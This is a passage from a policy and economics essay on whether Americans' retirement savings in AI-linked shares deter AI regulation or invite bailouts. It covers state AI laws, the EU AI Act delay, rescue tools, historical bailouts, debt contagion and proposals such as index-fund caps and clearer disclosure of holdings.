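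Governments also collect tax when people sell shares at a profit. California taxes these gains as ordinary income, at rates of up to 13.3%, so if a fall in AI shares cut taxable gains by $50 billion, the state might lose around $5 billion. Savers pay no capital gains tax on sales inside a 401(k), so this revenue comes from founders, employees with company shares and wealthy investors. Texas has no personal income tax, so if its officials protect AI share prices as eagerly as California's do, state tax revenue is unlikely to be the reason.

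### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for frontier AI, the most capable models, although their public pension funds hold shares in AI-linked firms. *New York RAISE Act* (the news site The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026) describe the main duties these laws impose.

| Law | Main duties for large developers | In force |
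|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | January 2027 |

These laws seem at first to contradict the constraint argument. California's largest public pension fund has more than $500 billion. If 30% of that is in American shares, and 40% of those shares are in the ten largest companies, the fund has at least $60 billion in those ten companies.

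But the laws cost shareholders almost nothing. Suppose each of the ten largest companies spent $100 million a year on compliance. That is surely too high, especially since several of them do not develop frontier models. Their combined profits of $800 billion would fall by $1 billion, or an eighth of 1%. The typical saver aged 55 to 64 would lose about $20, and the California fund about $75 million. These losses make *L* in the earlier inequality so small that an official could be very afraid of savers and still support the law, so even the strong version of the argument predicts that such laws will pass.

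The change to New York's law is more informative. The legislature's version allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, and Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated this down to $1 million after technology companies objected. The $9 million difference is less than a thousandth of 1% of the value of a $1 trillion company, so no saver could have noticed it. Lobbying, or Hochul's wish to match California's law, must explain the reduction.

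California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have been stricter. He began his veto message by noting that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he objected that the bill judged models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. He did not mention pensions. To test the argument properly, a state would have to consider a measure that would cost companies much more, such as the power to block the release of a profitable model. The Illinois audits come closer to that than anything in the other two laws, but they only produce reports.

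### The EU AI Act and its delay

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. European households keep more of their money in bank deposits and less in shares than American households do, and few of the companies with the most to lose from the Act are European. If retirement savings in AI firms make governments reluctant to regulate AI, European governments should find it easier to do so, and so far they have done more than the US government.

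The EU then postponed part of its AI Act. The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, in a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. The Commission's main reason was that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready, and several countries had not yet chosen the authorities that would enforce the rules. It also wanted to reduce costs for European companies. More than 40 European chief executives, including those of Airbus and ASML, had asked for a two-year pause that summer.

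The delayed rules cover "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Their start date moves from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts, it moves from August 2027 to August 2028.

The EU did not postpone the duties of companies that develop general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. Those duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. So the delay helped many businesses that sell or use AI in Europe but did much less for the American developers whose shares are in index funds. If Europe had been protecting investors in AI-linked firms, it would have had more reason to postpone the developers' duties instead.

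Fear of falling behind explains Europe's delay better than retirement savings do. ING's *Europe lags and regulation shifts* (2025) reported that Europe had only a handful of AI models and that a much smaller share of companies used AI there than in the United States. Europe shows that a government can hesitate over AI rules even when its voters own little of the industry. Savings could still have an effect in America, where the same worries exist and savers own more.

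### Comparing legislators' votes

Comparisons between whole states or continents leave too many differences unexplained. A better design would compare hundreds of legislators who voted on the same bill, and ask whether those whose constituents had more to lose were less likely to support it:

support for the rule = *a* + *b* × stake + *c* × party + *d* × donations + *j* × AI jobs + error

Here *stake* is the average amount that district residents hold in AI-linked firms through their retirement accounts. If these savings constrain regulation, *b* should be negative, and its size would show how much savers matter when party, donations and local AI jobs are held constant. The effect should also be larger in competitive seats, where members have more reason to worry about reelection.

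*The Political Economy of the US Mortgage Default Crisis* (Mian, Sufi and Trebbi, 2010) applied much the same design to another crisis. Members of the House were more likely to support a 2008 bill to help homeowners if more of their constituents had fallen behind on mortgages, especially in competitive districts. Donations from the financial industry predicted support for the bank rescue. So the method can link votes to both constituents' losses and lobbying.

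It will be harder to use for AI, partly because Congress has held so few suitable votes. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the ban was part of a huge budget bill on which almost everyone voted with their party. Curi (2026), in *Dems to test AI backlash in key House races*, reports that the Senate then removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. That vote and the House's 417 to 3 vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act involved too little disagreement to study. Lists of which members sponsored AI bills would be more useful, because each member decides separately whether to sponsor a bill.

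It is also difficult to measure how much retirement savings each congressional district has in AI firms. The Survey of Consumer Finances covers too few families to describe a single district. Tax records show how much people in each area withdraw from retirement accounts, but not how much remains in the accounts. Large employers must report what their retirement plans own, although a company's workers may live in several districts.

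The worst problem is that savers hold such similar investments that districts differ mainly in how much people have saved. Districts with large balances also have older, richer and better-educated voters, who may have different views on AI whatever they own. Controlling for income helps, but income and savings are so closely related that little independent variation in savings remains.

If people with large retirement accounts give money to candidates who protect share prices, donations are one way savings influence votes, and holding donations constant would understate the effect of savings. But leaving donations out of the analysis would attribute the influence of super PACs to savings. A careful study would report estimates with and without donations and treat them as a range.

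Even with a perfect measure of savers' stakes in AI firms, a study would miss small effects. Suppose party and the other factors predict most votes on a close bill, and half of the variation in stakes is independent of them. A study of all 435 House members could then reliably detect an effect only if a typical difference in stakes changed the probability of support by about six percentage points or more. Savers' influence could be smaller than that and still decide a close vote.

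Following the same legislators over time would avoid some of these difficulties. Sponsorship lists are dated, so a researcher could compare members before and after 5 November 2026. A district's wealth, age and party barely change in a few months. If savings matter, members whose constituents lost most should become less willing to sponsor limits on AI or more likely to withdraw their names. The researcher would repeat the comparison with bills unrelated to AI, such as limits on drug prices. If the same members also backed away from those, they were probably nervous about the economy in general.

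## Judging the pressure to rescue AI firms in a crash

Retirement savings are likely to influence policy most in a crash, when savers can already see their losses. But a government "rescue" can mean propping up share prices, repaying a company's lenders, keeping its data centres running, stopping its failure from spreading through the credit system, or compensating savers.

A hypothetical data-centre company has borrowed $24 billion. It loses customers, and its buildings and chips are now worth $15 billion. The lenders can expect about 63 cents on the dollar, and the shares are worthless. If the government pays the lenders the missing $9 billion, the shareholders still have nothing. If it lends the company money to operate during bankruptcy, the remaining customers keep their service, but lenders and shareholders both lose money. In either case, someone who holds the shares through an index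 fund could get nothing from the bailout.

### What each tool can reach

| Tool | Whom it helps first | What an index-fund saver gets | Who can approve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan guarantee | Lenders | A gain only if the company survives | Congress, or an agency with an existing loan programme |
| Equity stake | The company | A smaller slice of a safer company | Congress, or an agency with money to spend |
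| Government purchases and tax credits | Companies still selling or building | A slow gain through profits | Agencies for purchases, Congress for taxes |
| Federal Reserve emergency lending | Borrowers and the credit system | An indirect gain if markets recover | The Fed and the treasury secretary |
| Pension insurance | Members of failed company pensions | Nothing for a 401(k) | Automatic under existing law |

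A loan guarantee is most valuable to shareholders before a crash. If it cuts the interest rate on $24 billion of debt from 9% to 5.5%, the company saves $840 million a year. After a crash, most of the benefit goes to the lenders.

The best recent example of an equity stake is Intel, the chipmaker. In August 2025 the government took about 10% of the company for $8.9 billion, or $20.47 a share, which was below the market price. It used grants it had promised but not yet paid. The terms can be much harsher in an emergency. When the Fed rescued the insurer AIG in 2008, the government took almost 80% of the company.

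Purchases and tax credits work too slowly for a company that cannot pay its lenders next month. A 35% credit, the rate for American chip factories, would be worth $3.5 billion on $10 billion of new construction, but it would not help a finished data centre with no customers.

The Federal Reserve can act within days. In 2008 it lent to individual companies, but Congress restricted this power in 2010. An emergency programme must now be open to at least five borrowers, exclude insolvent ones and have the treasury secretary's approval. The Fed cannot buy company shares, but it can support corporate borrowing. On 23 March 2020 it announced a programme to buy company bonds, backed by Treasury money. The S&P 500 reached its low for the year that day and then began to rise, though this may also have been because Congress was close to agreeing a huge relief package.

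Holding up share prices directly would be very expensive. The ten largest companies are worth about $24 trillion, so buying 1% of them would cost $240 billion. Compensating savers would be even harder to defend. If those companies' share prices fell by half, defined-contribution plans would lose about $1.3 trillion. If Vanguard's accounts are typical, around two-thirds of any proportional compensation would go to the largest 18% of accounts.

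### The backstop that OpenAI disowned

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, raised the idea of federal help at a Wall Street Journal event on 5 November 2025. She spoke of "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen", which would let the company borrow more cheaply and put in less of its own money. Hours later she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop and that her use of the word had made her point unclear.

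Sacks, then the White House AI czar, replied the next day, "There will be no federal bailout for AI." He reasoned that the country had at least five major frontier model developers, so if one failed, others would take its place. Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions. He added that OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories. A few days before Friar spoke, OpenAI had asked the White House to extend the chip-factory tax credit to AI data centres.

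Sacks's argument covers the failure of one developer but not a crash that hits all five at once. On 24 November he wrote that AI investment accounted for half of economic growth, that a reversal would risk recession, and that "We can't afford to go backwards." Matthew Scherer, who wrote the Open Markets Institute's plan for a crash, treats this as an early sign of a bailout campaign. That reads a lot into a short post that promised no money. But Sacks was worried about growth, and Friar had cited AI's economic importance and the race with China, reasons that would apply even if savers had no money in AI firms.

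### Why it helps to seem too big to fail

In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, Anton Leicht argues that OpenAI gains from the impression that the government would save it, even if no rescue comes. He doubts that an actual bailout is the company's main aim, because a developer that needed one might never regain the trust of investors and the public.

The impression helps OpenAI because it makes politicians hesitate to withdraw favourable treatment, such as faster permits, when they might then have to preside over a stock market crash. It also reassures investors and foreign governments that are deciding whether to sign large deals with the company. Leicht thinks Friar's remark spoiled the impression by forcing the White House to rule out a rescue, a possibility that had been more useful when nobody discussed it.

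The first of these benefits is close to the constraint argument. Leicht calls a crash "political poison for any incumbent" and says OpenAI looks indispensable because of the stock market, the company's web of deals and AI's strategic value. But he gives three reasons to doubt that the government would pay for a rescue.

1. Governments save companies for their jobs or strategic importance and not for their market value. OpenAI employs few people, mostly in California, which is not a swing state.
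2. Other companies could reuse much of what a failed developer leaves behind, including its staff and computing power. Much of the planned spending is also on data centres that nobody has built yet.
3. AI is unpopular, so politicians in both parties could attack anyone who bailed it out.

The employment figures support the first reason. According to the Open Markets Institute, Nvidia and Alphabet together have about 230,000 employees, fewer than General Motors had in 2008, while OpenAI has roughly 4,000. These figures exclude the construction workers and suppliers who depend on data centres, many of them in Texas, Georgia and other states whose elections matter more to the industry.

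The second reason is sound for operations but has little bearing on creditors' losses. If a rival buys the imaginary company's data centres for $15 billion, the computers keep running, but the lenders still lose $9 billion. A long bankruptcy could also reduce what the lenders recover, because chips age quickly. Scherer says that large cloud companies replace theirs every two or three years.

Leicht expected the midterms to show how strongly voters opposed AI, and the results in Texas and elsewhere did. But this opposition would not necessarily prevent a rescue of AI firms, since Congress passed the hated bank rescue of 2008 within days of rejecting it.

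### What officials have offered since

The next proposal was for the government to own part of the developers. Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026) reports that Trump told reporters in June 2026 that a partnership with the companies would be "a beautiful thing". 证券时报's *突然全线暴跌，特朗普传出大消息* (2026), a report from China's Securities Times, says that Altman had first suggested the idea to Trump in early 2025. This suggests that it did not begin as a response to the market, although Trump made his remark on the day an index of chip shares fell by more than 10%. Officials discussed a version in which companies would give the government shares voluntarily and the returns would pay for public purposes. Sacks, who had left the White House by then, opposed it.

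*OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) covered reports in July that OpenAI might donate shares to the government. At the company's March valuation of $840 billion, 5% would be worth $42 billion. The donation would bring OpenAI no cash, so it would not be a rescue. But it could make a later rescue more likely, because the government would have its own financial reason to protect the company, whatever happened to 401(k)s.

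Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent sounded less willing to help. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that in September he refused to give AI developers a "liability shield" and said they could slow down whenever they liked. That remark was about who pays when AI causes harm, not about companies that run out of money. *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that on 22 October he dismissed the idea of "systemic" risks from the boom. In an interview six days later, when some AI-related bonds were yielding more than 10%, he said that the Treasury was monitoring AI financing but did not consider it a problem. *贝森特“安抚华尔街* (董), a Chinese account of the interview, adds his reason, which was that neoclouds (specialist companies that rent out computing power for AI) were only a small part of the industry. Treasury secretaries have good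 reason to sound calm, so these statements are weak evidence of what he would do in a crisis.

After the November sell-off, which NPR attributed to fears of a crackdown on AI, the administration became more supportive of the industry. On 12 November the White House urged federal agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents, which is in tension with Bessent's refusal in September. The Senate then approved the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would make it easier to build data centres and supply them with energy. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, call the bill a covert bailout. The law professor Cheryl Block used that term for help that hides its purpose, such as tax relief or looser rules. An overt bailout, by contrast, provides cash or guarantees.

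Calling faster permits a rescue stretches the term, because a healthy company would want them too and an insolvent one could not use them to pay its lenders. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer give a better example. In the summer, the Securities and Exchange Commission exempted some data-centre bonds from important rules on packaged debt. The exemption did not rescue anyone, but it made the debt easier to sell across the financial system. The more institutions hold such debt, the more of them will have reason to ask for help if it goes bad.

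The closest case to a rescue of a share price used no public money. Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026) reports that Trump intervened to restore Jensen Huang as Nvidia's chief executive, and that Nvidia's shares soared. Two days before the report appeared, Trump had blamed Democrats for more than $6 trillion in market losses, so he was certainly thinking about share prices that week. It is harder to tell whether his concern was savers, his own record or Nvidia. Senator Bernie Sanders responded that technology's "oligarchs", not taxpayers, should pay for any failures in the industry.

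On 20 November, Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) urged Democrats to commit, before they take over Congress, to rejecting public funds for the AI industry under any circumstances. In August, *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* (Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) had argued that refusing a bailout would help the party build a lasting majority. If that is right, a rescue could lose Democrats more votes than it won them from savers.

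Shares fell again on 4 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026). By then no federal official seems to have publicly proposed loans or guarantees for a failing AI company.

### The dot-com crash

The internet bust is the best test of whether savers' losses alone produce a rescue. About half of American families already owned shares, directly or through funds. Ramzanali (2026), in *After the AI Crash*, gathers these figures from histories of the period:

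- The Nasdaq lost about 80% of its value between March 2000 and October 2002 and took 15 years to recover.
- The whole American stock market lost $8.3 trillion.
- Seven in ten 401(k) accounts lost at least a fifth of their value.
- Of the 7,000 to 10,000 internet companies that had started up, 4,800 no longer existed by mid-2003.

The 401(k) figure is plausible if it leaves out new contributions. The S&P 500 fell by about half, so any account with more than 41% in a fund tracking it would have lost a fifth of its value.

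The government rescued none of the internet companies. The Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001, and the cuts helped shareholders in general, but they were also meant to fight a recession. The crash exposed accounting scandals, and savers' losses made legislators more willing to regulate. At the energy company Enron, about 60% of the money in the workers' 401(k) plan had been in Enron's own shares. Congress responded to the scandals in July 2002, less than four months before an election, with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened the rules on corporate accounting and passed the House by 423 votes to 3 and the Senate by 99 to 0.

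Congress did rescue the airlines during those years. A $15 billion package of grants and loan guarantees became law eleven days after the attacks of September 2001. Airlines were a tiny part of the stock market, so savers had lost far more on technology shares. But airlines employed many people in every state, other industries depended on them, and they could blame their trouble on the attacks.

Defenders of the constraint argument can say that savers are more exposed now. By the Open Markets Institute's count, the eight largest American technology companies made up 15% of the S&P 500 at the peak of the internet boom and 36% in March 2026. Automatic enrolment has also given retirement accounts to many workers who would not have had one in 2000. And the dot-com crash lasted two and a half years, so there was no single day when the government had to decide whether to step in. A faster crash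 among fewer companies would put officials under more pressure. Even so, the losses of 2000 to 2002 were several times larger than those of autumn 2026, and politicians responded with a law that most companies disliked.

### Lockheed and the carmakers

When Congress has saved individual companies, it has usually done so for defence or jobs. In 1971 Lockheed, one of the country's largest defence contractors, was close to bankruptcy. Congress guaranteed $250 million of its loans, about $1.9 billion in today's money. The Senate passed the measure by 49 votes to 48 and the House by 192 to 189. The loans were for a civilian airliner, but Lockheed's military work made the company hard to abandon, and supporters also warned about lost jobs. These concerns are enough to explain the result without assuming that Congress was protecting small shareholders.

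A year earlier, in 1970, Congress had refused to save the Penn Central railroad, although President Nixon and the Fed supported a rescue. The company went bankrupt, but the trains kept running, and Congress then created Amtrak to take over most passenger services. Meanwhile, the Fed lent freely to banks so that other companies could still borrow.

The rescue of General Motors and Chrysler in 2008 and 2009 was much larger, at about $80 billion. GM alone had 242,000 employees, and its collapse would have hurt suppliers and dealers across the Midwest. The government put GM through a quick bankruptcy and took about 61% of the new company. GM's old shareholders, including index funds, lost nearly all the money they had in its shares, even though the company survived.

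Retirement mattered in a different way in the GM case, because the company had promised defined-benefit pensions to hundreds of thousands of people. The new GM took over those plans. Otherwise, the federal pension insurer would have faced a huge bill and many retirees would have lost part of their income. The savers the government had to consider were GM's own workers and pensioners. AI developers have few employees and generally offer 401(k)s, so there is little pressure of this kind to rescue them.

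The Lockheed comparison could be more useful to the AI industry. Scherer argues that generative AI makes too many mistakes to be strategically important, but that claim has become much less convincing since March. After the attack on Hugging Face, a government will want access to some of these systems. But it needs only a working model and the computers to run it. It could buy both from a bankrupt developer, or rely on a developer that survived, without repaying any shareholders.

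Companies that ask for help also try to show they are not to blame. Scherer expects AI firms to blame regulators and hostile communities, and he thinks a recession with another cause would be lucky for them. After autumn 2026 they can also blame the war, higher interest rates and limits on data centres. A governor who has just limited data-centre construction might find it awkward to hear that her policy caused a bankruptcy, even if the company had borrowed too much before she took office.

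### Why debt could make an AI crash different

Most losses in the dot-com crash fell on shareholders. Shareholders who lose money do not owe it to anyone else, whereas a lender may have borrowed the money it lends or promised it to other people.

Suppose a life insurer has $100 billion of investments and owes its policyholders $92 billion. If $10 billion of those investments is data-centre debt that loses 40% of its value, the insurer loses $4 billion. That is only 4% of its investments, but half of the $8 billion that protects its policyholders. It may have to sell other bonds and stop lending. If many insurers do this together, companies with no connection to AI pay more to borrow. A retirement saver with 10% in AI shares that fell by the same 40% would also lose 4%, but the only effect would be a smaller balance.

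In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing to fund AI was adding to risks across the global financial system. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one place more likely to spread.

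Ramzanali gives examples of how complex the financing can be. Meta arranged $27 billion for a data centre in Louisiana through a separate company, which holds the debt so that it does not appear in Meta's accounts. Technology companies had moved at least $120 billion of debt off their books in this way by the end of 2025. In another project, worth $8 billion, Anthropic is the customer, JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs arranged the finance, and Google guaranteed it. Google also invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power. If Anthropic could not pay its rent, Google could lose money as an investor, a supplier and a guarantor.

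Much of this money comes from private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks. Pension funds and insurers supply a large part of it. Scherer cites a projection that private credit will put $800 billion into AI data centres over three years. If 30% of that were lost, investors would lose $240 billion. Lenders had $1.3 trillion in subprime mortgages outstanding in 2007, before the financial crisis. The AI loans look less dangerous by that measure, and the biggest bond issuers are among the most profitable companies in the world. But investors could find it hard to tell which institutions held bad AI loans, as they did with subprime mortgages in 2007, when many stopped lending to any institution that might hold them.

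Some bankers already assume the government will be needed. Ramzanali describes a JPMorgan analysis of how the industry could pay for $5 trillion of AI infrastructure. After the analysts had counted cash, shares and every kind of bond, $1.4 trillion was still unfunded, and they labelled this gap a need for alternative capital or government.

Debt also changes who decides whether to rescue a firm. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, regulators decided over a weekend, without a vote in Congress, to guarantee all its deposits, including those above the federal insurance limit. Scherer puts the loss at about $20 billion and blames pressure from wealthy technology investors. The deposit insurance fund, which banks pay for through fees, covered the loss, and the bank's shareholders got nothing.

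The form of a future rescue would be good evidence of its motive. Officials who wanted to protect 401(k)s would try to keep AI companies' shares from falling further. Officials who feared a credit crisis would help banks, insurers and perhaps pension funds, and let AI companies' shareholders take the losses. American governments have mostly taken the second approach. It would protect savers from a deeper recession, but their AI shares could still lose most of their value.

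### Two plans for a crash without bailouts

Scherer and Ramzanali both want the government to let AI companies fail and to spend its money on workers, but they disagree about how far the damage would spread. Scherer thinks technology companies are too unlike banks to cause real contagion, so ordinary bankruptcy would be enough. Ramzanali thinks an AI crash could resemble either the dot-com bust or the 2008 crisis, depending on the debt. The Bank of England's warning makes Ramzanali's caution look wiser, although Scherer also favours a faster form of bankruptcy for financial companies in case he is wrong.

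After a crash, Scherer would stop the technology giants from buying OpenAI, Anthropic or the neoclouds cheaply, because that would make the giants even more dominant. Ramzanali wants federal research centres and state governments to buy abandoned data centres and turn them into a public cloud that researchers could use. Scherer's rule would help Ramzanali's plan by removing the richest bidders, which would leave more for the government to buy. But fewer bidders would also mean lower prices, so lenders, including pension funds, would lose more.

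Ramzanali also wants Congress to ban a company from investing in customers who spend the money on the investor's products, if such deals helped cause the crash, and to require public disclosure of how every data centre is financed. He would separate the ownership of AI models from that of data centres. If the government did give a company money, he would want the public to get something in return, such as shares.

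Both plans are more complicated than "no bailouts" suggests. Scherer expects insurers, pension funds and electricity companies to be in serious trouble after a crash, and he wants the government to help the people who depend on them. But if the government gives money to an insurer that lost $4 billion on data-centre loans, public money covers the loss on those loans, so the people who financed the AI company lose less even though the company itself gets nothing.

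The plans also do little for the typical 401(k) saver. Scherer wants to help retirees who face ruin but does not say how, and Ramzanali's main proposals for workers are better unemployment insurance and public jobs. Both would help people who lose their jobs in the crash. But a 66-year-old who had planned to retire that year, and whose balance fell by a third, would get unemployment pay only if she also lost her job.

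## Choosing measures that loosen the tie

Lee would change how Americans save before a crash, whereas Ramzanali and Scherer would help people afterward. Her remedies are a larger Social Security pension or some other guaranteed income, default funds that no single sector can dominate, equal-weighted alternatives, easier ways out of the default, plain warnings about concentration, and stricter legal duties for whoever picks the funds. She regards all of them as preconditions for serious regulation.

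That is probably too strong, since none of these measures would reduce lobbying or the fear of China. But each could weaken one link in the constraint argument, as could some changes to the AI rules.

| Measure | What it would weaken | Cost | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caps or equal weights in default funds | Savers' stake in AI firms | Lower returns when the largest firms do best | Other shares fall too |
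| Larger public pension | The importance of the account in old age | Higher taxes | Does little for savers with the most at stake |
| Phased duties, early notice | The size and suddenness of the loss | Protection comes later | Investors price in future costs at once |
| Help for people near retirement | Anger among those who cannot wait | Public money or lower returns | Can turn into a promise about share prices |
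| Clear disclosure of holdings | Mistaken beliefs about the stake | Small | Makes losses easier to see |

### Capping the largest companies

The saver with 90% of her account in equities has about 22% of the account exposed to AI-linked shares. If her default fund could put no more than 2% of its American shares in any one company, the ten largest would make up at most 20% of those shares instead of 40%, and her exposure would drop to about 11%. A 30% fall in AI-linked shares would then directly cost her 3.3% of the account instead of 6.6%.

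The fund still has to invest the money it takes out of those companies. If it buys other shares and they fall as well, the cap helps less:

benefit = money moved × (fall in AI-linked shares − fall in the shares bought instead)

| When AI-linked shares fall 30%, other shares fall | Loss without the cap | Loss with the cap | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 6.6% | 3.3% | 3.3 points |
| 7.5% | 11.7% | 9.2% | 2.5 points |
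| 15% | 16.8% | 15.2% | 1.6 points |
| 30% | 27% | 27% | None |

On 5 November 2026 the rest of the S&P 500 seems to have fallen more than half as much as the ten largest companies. In a crash like that, the cap would reduce the saver's loss by less than 2% of her account, and Lee's senator would still have to explain a 15% drop. Moving the money into bonds would protect her better but would probably leave her less to retire on.

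A capped fund would also have earned less in 2023 and 2024. The equal-weighted version of the S&P 500, which puts the same amount into every company, returned about 14% in 2023 and 13% in 2024, while the ordinary index returned about 26% and 25%. A fund that halved the weight of the largest companies might have given up half of that gap, or six points a year. American shares make up 54% of this saver's account, so she would have ended the two years with roughly 6% less. That is nearly twice the loss the cap would prevent in a 30% fall with no spillover. In 2022, however, the equal-weighted index lost about 12% and the ordinary one 18%.

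No one knows whether the next ten years will look more like 2022 or 2024. Supporters of a cap can point out that, by Lee's figures, the ten companies made up nearly 41% of the index's value in 2025 but only 32% of its earnings. Investors were therefore paying nearly 50% more for each dollar of profit at those companies than at the rest of the index, though faster growth may yet justify the higher price.

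Defined-contribution plans hold about $2.6 trillion of shares in the ten companies. If a law made them sell half of it quickly, other investors would have to buy $1.3 trillion of shares, probably at lower prices, and the remedy would cause the loss that legislators are thought to fear. Applying the cap only to new contributions would avoid this, but older savers' accounts would hardly change before they retired.

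Capping a sector instead of single companies requires someone to decide which companies belong to it. The standard industry classification puts Amazon with retailers and carmakers, and Alphabet and Meta with media and telephone companies, so a cap on "technology" would miss all three. A cap on "AI companies" would start an argument about whether Apple is one, and every borderline company would have a reason to lobby.

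Equal-weighted funds avoid that argument. The ten companies would make up 2% of such a fund's American shares, and this saver's exposure would be about 1%. But the fund has to keep selling shares that have risen and buying shares that have fallen, which adds trading costs. Offering an equal-weighted fund as an option would also change little, because savers with small balances overwhelmingly stay in the default fund. Lee's exit options have the same weakness, since they would mostly attract people who already choose their own funds.

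### A larger public pension

Expanding Social Security would make people depend less on their retirement accounts without changing the accounts themselves. Palladino also recommends this in *Retirement Savings in the Dark*, published in Dollars & Sense.

For the typical older saver, though, the account already matters less than Lee suggests. Social Security pays the average retired worker roughly $25,000 a year. A saver with the median balance for ages 55 to 64 who withdraws 4% a year gets another $4,300. If the ten largest companies fell by 30% and nothing else moved, she would lose about $5,200 from her account and about $200 a year in income, less than 1% of her total income. A bigger pension would make that percentage smaller. It would make the least difference to retirees with $1 million in their accounts, who are the savers most likely to call a senator's office.

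Social Security pays out about $1.6 trillion a year, so a 10% increase would cost around $160 billion annually. Congress also has to deal with a shortfall in the early 2030s, when the pension trust fund is due to run out. There are good reasons to want a larger public pension, but expanding it would be a slow and very expensive way to get an AI safety bill passed.

### Making the rule itself hurt less

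Legislators can give companies a few years to comply. This lowers the cost of complying but does little to protect share prices, because investors value shares on the profits they expect in the future. Suppose a rule will permanently reduce a company's profits by 5%, and that profits grow at 6% a year while investors require a 9% return. If the rule starts at once, the shares lose 5% of their value. If it starts in three years, they still lose about 4.6% now.

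Early notice also helps by spreading out the loss. When the odds of a law rise slowly, prices fall slowly too. A 5% fall over ten months would take about a tenth of 1% from the saver's account each month, and new contributions would usually hide it. But early notice also gives companies more time to frighten their shareholders, as the utilities did in 1935. The law may also come too late. Amodei warned in September 2026 of a disaster within 6 to 12 months, which a duty that took effect three years later could not prevent.

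People close to retirement have the best claim to special treatment, since they cannot wait for prices to recover. Default funds could hold fewer shares as savers approach retirement. If savers aged 55 to 64 had 40% in equities instead of 67%, their exposure to the ten companies would fall from 16% to under 10%, and they would also lose less if other shares fell. But many of them will live another 30 years and need some growth. Congress could also suspend the rule that makes older Americans withdraw a minimum from their accounts each year, as it did for 2009 and 2020, so that they don't have to sell at low prices. Those suspensions helped only people who could afford to leave the money in their accounts.

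Cash compensation is riskier. If the government promised to cover any loss beyond 10% on AI-linked shares in workplace plans, a 30% fall would cost it about $520 billion, and each further percentage point would add $26 billion. Plan managers would have less reason to avoid these shares, and investors might pay more for them because savers would be slower to sell. Above all, the Treasury would lose money whenever a new rule lowered AI share prices, so a promise meant to free officials from savers' anger would give them a budgetary reason to oppose the rule.

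The promise would also be hard to limit. Nobody could separate the part of the fall caused by a law from the part caused by debt, interest rates or a war, so savers would ask to be compensated for all of it. Help based on age and income, such as a temporary supplement for poor retirees, avoids most of this problem because it commits the government to supporting people whatever happens to Nvidia.

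### Telling savers what they own

Lee suggests that the Securities and Exchange Commission require index funds to explain their concentration in terms savers understand. A young worker's statement could show that about $4,100 of her savings is in ten companies, and that a 10% fall in those companies' shares would cost her less than she contributes in a month.

Showing savers on each yearly statement how much of their pension depends on AI might weaken the constraint. Anyone who has read that nearly half of an index fund depends on AI may be relieved to learn that her own figure is closer to a fifth. But it might also strengthen the constraint, because many savers have never connected their pension with AI companies and the statement would make the connection for them. In the English experiment, £50 of shares was enough to shift people's politics. A yearly percentage would hold savers' attention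 far less than the experiment's weekly trading did, but nobody has tested a label of this kind.

Savers are entitled to know what they own, even if the political effect is unwelcome. But a label that listed only the possible loss, and not what a rule might prevent, would repeat the imbalance Lee complains about.

### Accounts for children

While Lee looks for ways to loosen the tie, the federal government has been giving children shares. Since 4 July 2026 it has paid $1,000 into a "Trump Account" for any child born from 2025 to 2028 whose parents apply. Relatives can add up to $5,000 a year, and nobody can withdraw money until the child turns 18 (Zagorsky, 2026, *Nvidia and Apple get a cut of every baby's $1,000 Trump Account*). *Trump Accounts surpass 6 million signups* (InvestmentNews) reports strong demand but also concern about a wealth gap.

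At first, all the money in Trump Accounts goes into a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Parents will later be able to choose among four other funds, but these also track broad American indexes, according to the Treasury Department's *Treasury Announces Investment Lineup for Trump Accounts*. The law requires the savings to stay in a diversified index fund of American shares during the account's "growth period" (Georgetown University, 2026). The Treasury has since proposed further rules on fees and on how broad the funds must be, but its announcement, *U.S. Treasury Proposes Common Sense and Low-Cost Investment Rules for Trump Accounts*, mentions no limit on the weight of a single company.

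A child's exposure is about 40%, nearly twice that of a young worker, because the account has no bonds or foreign shares. But even if all of the roughly 14 million eligible babies got an account, the government's money would put less than $6 billion into ten companies worth $24 trillion. Zagorsky expects the accounts to boost American share prices, but the first deposits are too small to have a noticeable effect. A child with only the government's deposit would lose $40 if the ten companies' shares fell 10%.

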